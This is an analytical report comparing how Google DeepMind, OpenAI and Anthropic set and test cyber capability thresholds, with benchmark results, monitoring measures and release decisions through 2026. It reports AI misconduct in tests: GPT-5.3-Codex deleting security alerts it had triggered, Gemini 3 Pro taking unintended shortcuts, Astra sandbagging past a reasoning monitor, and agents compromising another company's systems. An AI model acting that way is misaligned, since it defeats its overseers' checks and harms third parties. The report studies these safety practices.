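How far Google can safely raise the threshold depends on how much models improve between assessments. Suppose that the CCL corresponds to a score of 100, that each new model gains 20 points, and that the alert threshold is 60. A model scores 62, and Google raises the threshold to 75. This is safe because a model that just misses the new threshold, with 74, would be followed by one with 94, which is still below the CCL. The next model scores 82, and Google raises the threshold to 90. Now a model could score 89 without reaching the threshold, and the next would score 109. Both increases followed a score below the CCL, but only the first was safe. If each model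 gained 30 points instead, the first increase would also have been unsafe, because a model scoring 74 would be followed by one scoring 104.

Google's condition that the safety buffer must remain appropriate would rule out the second increase if Google estimated the rate of progress correctly. But Google could overestimate the remaining distance, and the damage would be the same whether the error was honest or self-serving. The framework doesn't require Google to publish either the old or the new threshold, or to get an outsider's agreement.

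A newer model can fall below an alert threshold because the definition has changed, and this has already happened once. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the revised framework, which Google described as better calibrated to real-world harm. The revision may well have been an improvement, and Google kept Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards in that area as a precaution. Gemini 3 Pro still reached the cyber alert threshold under the revised framework.

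The earlier approach seems better. Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google could respond to a model that was still far from the critical capability level by adding harder tests, in effect setting a second alert threshold above the first. The second threshold would be informative about new models, and the first would remain as a fixed point for comparison.

 

### Tracked capability levels

A model that reaches Google's alert threshold may be harmless, but a successor could soon reach the CCL. Google's tracked capability levels, by contrast, concern the harm that a model could do now. For example, a model reaches the tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to attackers with low to medium resources creates a material risk of an attack with significant consequences.

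Tracked levels and alert thresholds also lead to different obligations. Before releasing a model at a tracked level for misuse, Google has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable. It needs a full safety case only at a CCL. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google has to assess it more closely and prepare a response plan, but the threshold sets no such condition on release. Google sets alert thresholds only for CCLs, so there is no separate warning as a model approaches a tracked level.

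Version 3.1 has no tracked level for cyber. Suppose a model made ordinary ransomware gangs somewhat more productive, which led to many more attacks on small businesses but no severe harm. If there were a tracked level, Google would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before releasing the model, whereas now the safeguards depend on what Google puts in its response plan. Google has already deployed cyber safeguards for models that had only reached the alert threshold, so a tracked level would mainly turn an existing practice into a requirement.

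### How Google built its cyber tests

Google's older tests were capture-the-flag challenges at three levels: a public set for college students, an in-house set for graduate students, and a set from the training platform Hack The Box for experienced professionals. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Because nearly all the easy challenges were solved and almost none of the hard ones, the tests gave little indication of whether a new model was better than the last. They also covered only some parts of an attack. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) points out that a poor result could rule out full automation, but that the model might still speed up human attackers in the parts the tests left out.

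Google therefore built a "key skills" benchmark from intelligence about real attacks and advice from experts. It covers four skills:

- reconnaissance, or finding and using information about a target
- developing hacking tools
- using existing tools
- operational security, or staying hidden during and after an attack

An outside vendor supplied 48 challenges, of which 8 were easy, 28 medium and 12 hard. Each tests a single bottleneck, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability.

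To interpret the results, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber-attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms. It divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

A hypothetical example shows why the range of skills matters. If an attack costs $100,000 and half of that goes to developing tools and exploits, a model that makes this half 90% cheaper reduces the total to $55,000. To reach $10,000, the tenfold reduction in the 2025 CCL, the model would have to help with nearly every phase.

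Google expected the first set of challenges to become too easy for models, so by November 2025 it had developed a second, harder set with the same vendor. Each of the 13 new challenges simulates a complete attack, in which the model might have to gather information, exploit a vulnerability, map the network behind it and then exploit another. The set covers seven typical chains of attack.

Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one attempt. That suits a warning system, but it means more attempts can raise the total. A model with a 3% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has a 26% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, 78% in 50 and over 99% in 200. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 30 and 50 attempts per key-skills challenge and other models in that round between 10 and 30. In the Gemini 3 Pro round, the range was 10 to 200.

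### Gemini 2.5 Pro sets off the alarm

| Model | Hard key-skills challenges solved | Complete attacks solved | Cyber alert threshold | Cyber CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | 4 of 12 | – | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 version | 4 of 12 | – | Already reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, technical report | 6 of 12 | – | Reached | Not reached |
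| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | No count given | No count given | Reached | Not reached |

The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved 6 of the 8 easy key-skills challenges and 11 of the 28 medium ones. Google concluded that models might reach the CCL in the foreseeable future. Its response plan was to test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

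For the May version, Google relied on the March test results for biological weapons, AI research and deceptive alignment (the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control). It could no longer do that for cyber, so it reran part of the cyber suite. The May version solved one fewer easy challenge and two more medium ones, for a total of 22 out of 48 instead of 21. That difference is small enough that it could easily be chance.

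By the time of the technical report, the model was solving 7 easy, 14 medium and 6 hard challenges. Google called its performance on the hard ones surprisingly good and thought a revision within the next few months might reach the CCL. Outside testers, who tried the May version in simulated company networks, also found it markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Google argued that the model was below the CCL because it still failed many of the hard challenges, which most resemble real attacks. That is plausible given how demanding a tenfold cost reduction is, but the argument is qualitative. A model that solves half of a set of professional-level tasks could already save an attacker a lot of money, and the test result doesn't measure how much.

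### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder test

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in November 2025, nearly double the earlier result. In two of the 11, it found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's specialists read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted them as solved.

Some of the increase may have come from the testing conditions. Google let Gemini 3 Pro search the web and allowed up to 200 attempts on some challenges, whereas for Gemini 2.5 it mentioned only running commands and Python scripts. The result is good evidence of what Gemini 3 Pro could do, but weaker evidence of how fast Gemini models were improving.

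Only one hard challenge in the first set remained unsolved, so that set could hardly show how far the model was from the CCL. Google relied on the new set instead. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro couldn't complete any of the 13 attacks, which Google took as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. Google's cybersecurity experts review the test results before deciding whether a model has reached the CCL. Outside testers agreed that hard tasks remained difficult for the model, although it was faster than people at some simpler ones.

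The score of zero is limited evidence, because pass-or-fail scoring doesn't show how far the model got. The CCL also concerns help to human attackers, who could take over where the model gets stuck, and Google itself treats partial automation as a way for AI to make attacks cheaper. The new set answers the earlier objection about missing parts of an attack, because it covers far more of them, but counting completed stages would have been much more informative than counting completed attacks.

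Google continued to deploy cyber safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. The CCL had changed two months earlier, so the finding doesn't show whether the model would have reached the old one, which specified a tenfold cost reduction.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro

In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. Because earlier models had also passed the threshold, Google did additional cyber testing with and without Deep Think, a mode in which the model uses more computing power to reason.

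Deep Think's extra reasoning showed no sign of increasing cyber ability, even with a lot of computing power, and the model performed considerably worse once Google took its computing cost into account. Cost matters because an expensive model saves an attacker less money, but it matters less to a state or a large criminal group that cares mainly about whether an attack works.

The card does not give the number of challenges solved. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that Google had provided only a quick summary of its framework tests. The missing cyber numbers matter because the main evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL was that it had completed no attacks from start to finish. An improved model that still completed none would be about as far from the CCL as Gemini 3 Pro, while one that completed three or four would be much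 closer.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the "cannot rule out" finding

When Google can't tell whether a model has reached a CCL, given the uncertainty in its evidence and threat models, it classifies the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. It initially gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think this classification for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Later analysis showed that the model had not reached that CCL, so the classification can reflect the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the model.

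If a model completed several of the 13 attacks, Google could not rule out the cyber CCL with the main argument it used for Gemini 3 Pro. It would need other evidence, such as a trial showing that attackers gain little from the model, or a cost estimate showing that the savings are too small to add severe harm.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October 2026, first to a selected group of cyber defenders. They got access through Google's Fairwind Program, and Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). The defenders received the model without its cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers were to get access later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

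Google had already deployed cyber safeguards for models that had only reached the alert threshold, so this release order doesn't by itself show that Argon reached the CCL. The order does fit the framework's approach to deployment risk, in which a small private release may be much safer than a public one. The model no longer refuses dangerous requests from the defenders, so preventing misuse depends on Google choosing the right people and on those people keeping their accounts secure.

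Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment against the cyber CCL and independent outside testing. It also includes tests of how much cyber misuse the safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions). These safeguard tests matter most for the wider release, where Google can't vet every user.

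## How does OpenAI get from automated scores to a High or Critical cyber finding?

OpenAI first runs automated tests to see whether a model might have reached High or Critical. If the scores leave the question open, experts investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends a classification, and the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI based its two most important cyber findings on different kinds of evidence. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High because the model had passed every automated test, although OpenAI had no proof that it had the dangerous ability. In September 2026 it found that Astra met the Critical threshold, largely because its experts had watched the model break into a browser and an operating system.

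### From a score to a decision

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, calls the automated tests "scalable evaluations". They measure proxies, which are tasks that stand in for an ability too dangerous or too expensive to test directly. Each test has an indicator threshold, a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that a model "may have reached a capability threshold". The process then runs as follows:

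1. Staff run the automated tests on every model the framework covers before releasing it.
2. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them.
3. The Safety Advisory Group concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, concludes that it hasn't, or asks for a deep dive.
4. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
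5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's board of directors can reverse it.

When a model scores above an indicator threshold, the group still has to weigh all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, before deciding whether the model has reached High or Critical. The framework describes closing the case without further action only for models that score below the indicator thresholds, so a higher score should lead either to a finding or to more research. But OpenAI doesn't specify how many tests a model has to pass before either happens.

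OpenAI also uses deep dives to check whether the automated tests measure the right things, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The group can order one even when a model's scores suggest that it is only nearing Critical. There is no equivalent rule for a model nearing High, although OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross either threshold.

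The group's power is limited. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reject its advice, and can decide without it.

### What disappeared with the Medium level

The 2023 Beta version of the framework had four levels for cyber. Version 2 kept the top two and reworded them.

| Level | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with work such as translation or data analysis | None |
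| Medium | Makes skilled attackers much faster at key tasks | None |
| High | Unaided, develops proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carries out an attack from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets |
| Critical | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Does the first in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the second as before |

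Medium was a weaker warning than its place in the table suggests, because reaching it did not oblige OpenAI to do anything new. Under the Beta, the company could release any model that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place.

The label was also ambiguous. OpenAI gave each model one score before safeguards and another after them, so a "Medium" model could be moderately good at hacking, or very good at it but reliably refuse to help. Only the score before safeguards indicates how close a model is to High. In version 2, OpenAI stopped rerunning capability tests on safeguarded models, a practice it called flawed.

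Outsiders lost a visible step before High that didn't depend on OpenAI choosing to draw attention to it. In return, each of the two remaining levels has specific obligations. High may also come sooner under the new wording, since a "reasonably hardened" target is easier to attack than a hardened one. That makes up for some of the lost warning, because strong safeguards become compulsory at a somewhat lower level of skill.

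OpenAI has since used forecasts as a less formal signal. In November 2025 it described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and predicted that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". It repeated the prediction for GPT-5.2-Codex. A forecast like this can be more informative than a Medium rating, but OpenAI is not required to include one.

OpenAI's separate legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does have a cyber level below High. This is Tier 1, the lowest of three tiers, which ranges from help no better than public resources to material technical help with live attacks that use known methods. Tier 2 is close to High but refers specifically to the model's help to small organizations. Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical.

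Tier 1 covers too wide a range to replace Medium. Practically any chatbot falls within it, so learning that a model has reached it is not informative. The legal framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The testing process is broadly the same, with automated tests first and expert evidence to validate them.

### Three tests for High

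OpenAI chose its tests by studying past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm through the routes in its definition of High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), all of these incidents required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. The company matched each skill with a test.

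| Test | Skill | How a model scores | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | At least one success in 12 attempts at a challenge | The attack paths are scripted in advance |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | The share of single attempts that succeed | Covers only web applications |
| Cyber Range | Complete attacks | At least one success in 16 attempts at a scenario | No active defenders, and less clutter than a real network |

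The scoring rules make a big difference. If a model succeeds on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, it has a 93% chance of solving a capture-the-flag challenge at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.8¹²) and a 97% chance of solving a Cyber Range scenario at least once in 16 (1 − 0.8¹⁶). It would score only 20% on CVE-Bench, which measures the success rate per attempt. OpenAI wants CVE-Bench to be strict because its staff consider the vulnerabilities fairly simple, and because an attacker who often makes mistakes will find it hard to run a large operation unnoticed.

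OpenAI regards passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It takes a failure on any one of them as evidence that the model is below the threshold. If the model passes all three, OpenAI concludes only that it can't rule out High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the pass marks "canary thresholds".

This is a sensible way to read imperfect tests, but requiring a pass on all three makes it easier to miss a model that has reached High. Suppose a model has all three skills, and each test independently has a 10% chance of wrongly failing it. The model would pass all three only 73% of the time (0.9³), so OpenAI would wrongly rule out High in 27% of cases. The Safety Advisory Group can correct such an error by looking at other evidence. Ordering a deep dive whenever a model passes two of the three would be safer still.

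The text of the system cards doesn't give the cyber pass marks as numbers. OpenAI discloses more for biology. On one laboratory troubleshooting test, for example, the indicator threshold is 36.4%, based on the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

Two of the cyber marks can be narrowed down. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on capture-the-flag challenges and did not pass, so that mark was above 76%. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on "operational consistency", the skill CVE-Bench measures. If OpenAI was referring to that test and kept the mark the same, the mark was above 87% and no higher than 90%.

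OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges three times each for GPT-5.3-Codex, for a total of 102 attempts. A difference of three percentage points is therefore about three attempts, which could easily be luck.

### From 27% to the first High model

| Model | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range | Cyber classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 27% | – | – | Not High |
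| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 76% | Below the pass mark | 9 of 15 | Not High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | About the same as GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 8 of 15 | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Passed | 90% | 12 of 15 | Treated as High |

The Cyber Range figures come from the February 2026 version of the test, which OpenAI had made harder. Results on an earlier version had also improved sharply after GPT-5. GPT-5 failed all four scenarios for which OpenAI reported its results, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four.

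OpenAI attributed much of the jump from 27% to 76% to compaction, which lets a model condense its earlier work and continue after filling its working memory. Hacking produces long logs, so a model without compaction may run out of memory while it still has approaches to try. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fill its memory up to ten times.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score nearly tripled in one set of tests, but Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found no improvement over GPT-5 in tests that didn't make full use of compaction. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, compared with 17, 11 and 1 for GPT-5.

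Both results can be right, because they measured the model under different conditions. For a warning system, OpenAI's own result is the better guide, since attackers can use compaction too. An outside tester without enough time to set up the model properly would have given false reassurance.

The Safety Advisory Group recommended against classifying GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High. It also advised leadership to make the cyber tests harder, speed up work on safeguards, make sure outside testers could bring out a model's full ability, and consider whether the framework had missed other routes to harm. An early-warning system should prompt action like this before a model reaches the threshold.

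OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025) announced that the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. In effect, every new model triggered a warning before it was tested, which was tolerable because the warning led only to preparation.

The announcement described High in different words from the framework. A model could qualify by developing working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, which sounds harder than anything in the framework's definition. It could also qualify if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions, which sounds easier than automating them. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, and it returned to the framework's wording in the system card that followed.

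GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, was the first model to pass all three tests. The clearest improvement was on the Cyber Range, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, figure out how it worked and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

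The 12 passes may slightly understate the model's capability. In a scenario about evading detection, the model set off too many alerts to be allowed to finish. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. After OpenAI closed the loophole, the model failed on later attempts, and OpenAI recorded the scenario as a failure. Google, by contrast, had counted Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcut solutions as successes. OpenAI's choice measures the intended skill more cleanly, but it excludes a method that a real intruder would have used.

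Irregular's results were again less alarming. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 53% at evasion. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model, had scored 100%, 80% and 53%, though the software around the model was different. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

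### Treating a model as High without proof

OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High and was treating it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it on X as "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Altman's post presents High capability as a finding, although OpenAI had only been unable to rule it out.

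The precaution was still reasonable, mainly because it inconvenienced users so little. Anyone logged in kept access to the model's advanced cyber abilities by default. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity through a new program, Trusted Access for Cyber, and OpenAI routed some high-risk requests to a weaker model. If GPT-5.3-Codex was below the High threshold, these controls created some unnecessary work for security professionals, but if it was above the threshold, waiting for proof could have let attackers use it with weaker controls in the meantime.

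The drawback is that nobody knows when an OpenAI model first had High ability. Without that date, it's hard to tell whether models crossed the canary thresholds too early, on time or too late, and so whether similar thresholds would work for Critical. A deep dive after release could have answered the question at no risk to the public, since the safeguards were already in place.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

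OpenAI had judged its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol to be High but not Critical. It relied on both early test results and its experts' views when it gave notice on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

OpenAI planned safeguards for customers and also restricted its own staff, who had to work with Astra in isolated environments with limited access to networks and tools. It strengthened the encryption of the model's weights and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and tests. It also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model, and to recommend security controls to outside testers.

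OpenAI described the monitoring in more detail on August 18. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces text and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. For a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring, a response to a finding that was still only "cannot rule out", added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

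On September 1, OpenAI concluded from automated tests and expert-supervised attacks that Astra met the Critical threshold.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: working out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular): attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
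| CyScenarioBench (Irregular): attacks with many stages | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered from its training data, so the score is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

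The supervised attacks are the strongest evidence because they most closely match the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra's first target was a widely used browser. In 29 hours, it combined several unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran code on the computer. The experts then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defenses in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

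The Critical threshold requires exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI's own experts reported success against only two targets. Irregular also reported previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let an outsider read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

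The finding seems right to me only if "many" is read cautiously, which is appropriate because the tests set a lower bound on what Astra can do. The wording of the 2023 Beta would have been harder to satisfy. Nothing OpenAI published comes close to showing exploits "across all software projects", so the case would have depended on whether Astra could devise new kinds of attack by itself.

The two stages had different roles in the High and Critical findings. For GPT-5.3-Codex, passing the automated tests was enough to trigger the precaution. The text of Astra's system card gives no indicator threshold for any cyber test, although it gives one for each of the four biology tests now used for Critical. OpenAI had also retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because models scored too high on them for the results to be informative. The cyber scores improved greatly, but readers can't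 tell what score would have counted as a warning.

CyScenarioBench could have been a good way to track models' progress from High towards Critical, because a model can reach High without solving any of its challenges. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none in February, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of 10, and Astra solved 9, though the challenges may have changed in the meantime.

Another weakness of automated tests is that a model like Astra can score low on purpose, and OpenAI relies on low scores to rule a threshold out. When testers told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behavior reliably if the model attempted it. This weakens any future finding that a model is safely below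 a threshold, but not the Critical finding, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

### The terms of release

On September 1, OpenAI declined to give a release date for Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

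At first, OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to do advanced cyber work, with wider access for defenders to follow through its Daybreak Blue program. For everyone else, it relied on refusals and monitoring. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave accounts that looked risky a model that refused a broader range of requests.

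A second set of monitors watched for harmful actions that no user had asked for. They could stop a task automatically, and OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The Safety Advisory Group and leadership judged these protections sufficient for a public launch. That judgment matters more than the Critical label, because under the framework OpenAI can sell a Critical model once it considers the safeguards good enough.

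### How much time did each warning give?

| Warning | What it gave notice of | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025: OpenAI expects models to reach High soon | First release treated as High, February 5, 2026 | 79 days |
| December 10, 2025: OpenAI plans as though each new model could be High | The same release | 57 days |
| February 5, 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Notice that Astra might be Critical, August 7, 2026 | 183 days |
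| August 7, 2026: OpenAI can't rule out Critical for Astra | Critical finding, September 1, 2026 | 25 days |
| The same notice | Public release, September 3, 2026 | 27 days |

The two warnings before GPT-5.3-Codex were useful. In December OpenAI said it would soon introduce a trusted access program for defenders, and the program was ready when the model was released. The company described the safeguards as the product of months of work, so a warning on release day would have been far too late. The notice period was also longer than in biology, where Axios reported that OpenAI issued a similar warning in June 2025 and released a High model in July.

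The August notice is harder to judge, because the right measure of its lead time depends on who is at risk. For the public, it came 27 days before release, and OpenAI used the time to strengthen and test its protections. But a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, so the warning should come before the model has the ability. By that standard, the lead time was zero at best, because Astra already existed.

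OpenAI was also better prepared in August than its warning system alone would have made it, because it had already begun tightening its training environments after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber test. Without that incident, more of the work would have had to start on August 7.

The 183 days after the first High classification were OpenAI's best opportunity to prepare for Critical. High already required strong security and, for large-scale internal use, protection against a model that acts on its own. An indicator threshold for Critical, applied to unfinished versions of Astra, might have warned OpenAI early enough to use part of those six months to prepare.

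In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, it still described the revision as future work, and two weeks later it classified Astra under the 2025 definition.

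## What triggers fuller cyber assessment at Anthropic, whose scaling policy sets no cyber threshold?

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) does not require fuller testing when a model reaches a set level of cyber capability. Anthropic runs cyber tests on its major models anyway. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but it made that decision outside the RSP. Anthropic's predefined levels of cyber capability are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

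### A check for notable change, then full testing

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic assessed its models in two stages. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first did a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. A model qualified if it had made the 4x gain in effective compute described earlier, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order full testing at any time. Otherwise, Anthropic had no duty to test further.

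The comprehensive assessment was much more demanding. Staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, which took four kinds of evidence:

- an account of the likeliest and most damaging routes to harm, with an argument that staff had left no important route untested
- test results showing that the model lacked the necessary skills, and an explanation of why the tests came out as they did
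- attempts to get dangerous help from the model with the resources of a realistic attacker, using versions without safety training in case someone jailbroke the model or stole its weights
- informal forecasts of how much the scores would rise before the next round

Staff put all this in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. If they chose to release the model, they first shared the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board.

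If the case wasn't good enough, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It would then move from its baseline ASL-2 safeguards to the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by most non-state groups. It would also check that the model didn't need even stricter safeguards. Anthropic expected that it might spend a long time unable to show either that its models were close to a threshold or that they were safely below it.

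This is a good rule for an early-warning system because it makes poor measurement count as a warning. If the tests are too weak to show that a model is safe, the developer has to add safeguards. Without such a rule, weak tests tend to lead to fewer safeguards because they reveal less cause for concern.

### "Cyber Operations" had no threshold

The comprehensive assessment depended on thresholds, which version 2.2 of the policy set only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Anthropic listed cyber in a separate table of abilities that needed significant investigation. The "Cyber Operations" entry covered the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples were discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

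Anthropic promised to consult cyber experts, run specialized tests before or after release, and record notable results alongside its Capability Reports. It would also consider giving users different levels of access or releasing models in phases. But it named no score that would trigger these steps and no safeguard that had to follow. It wrote that cyber capabilities might eventually need ASL-3 protection, but that they might not, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. It hoped to settle the question in a future version of the policy.

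The 4x trigger could miss a model that had improved mainly at hacking. The Responsible Scaling Officer could still have ordered a comprehensive assessment, but staff would have compared the model with the weapons and research thresholds, and could have finished without running any cyber tests. The rule about unconvincing cases wouldn't have helped either, because it applied when Anthropic failed to show that a model was below a threshold, and Anthropic had not set one for cyber.

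Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic agreed to study Cyber Operations but set no threshold for it, writing that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". Any table that lists Cyber Operations beside OpenAI's High or Google DeepMind's CCL is therefore comparing a commitment to study a capability with thresholds for it. A February 2026 summary by the Frontier Model Forum could easily lead readers to conclude that every member had a cyber threshold. It said that all members had published frameworks identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and it listed capability thresholds among the core components of such frameworks.

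Anthropic had some reason to wait before setting a cyber threshold, because an early one would probably have needed rewriting. Google DeepMind has rewritten its cyber thresholds twice since 2024, and OpenAI has rewritten its own once. But even a rough threshold would have required staff to check each notably more capable model against it and defend the result in writing. Anthropic accepted rough thresholds for AI research for that reason, and revised them several times.

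### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended the two-stage assessment. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argued that this could backfire, because if one careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated the steps it would take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and said it couldn't commit to the industry-wide steps alone.

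The new policy has a table with four capability thresholds:

- help with making known chemical or biological weapons
- help with developing new ones
- AI in high-stakes settings that could carry out sabotage
- AI that automates research

Anthropic had hoped to settle on a cyber threshold in a later version of its policy, but this version's table has no row for cyber, and the list of abilities to investigate is gone.

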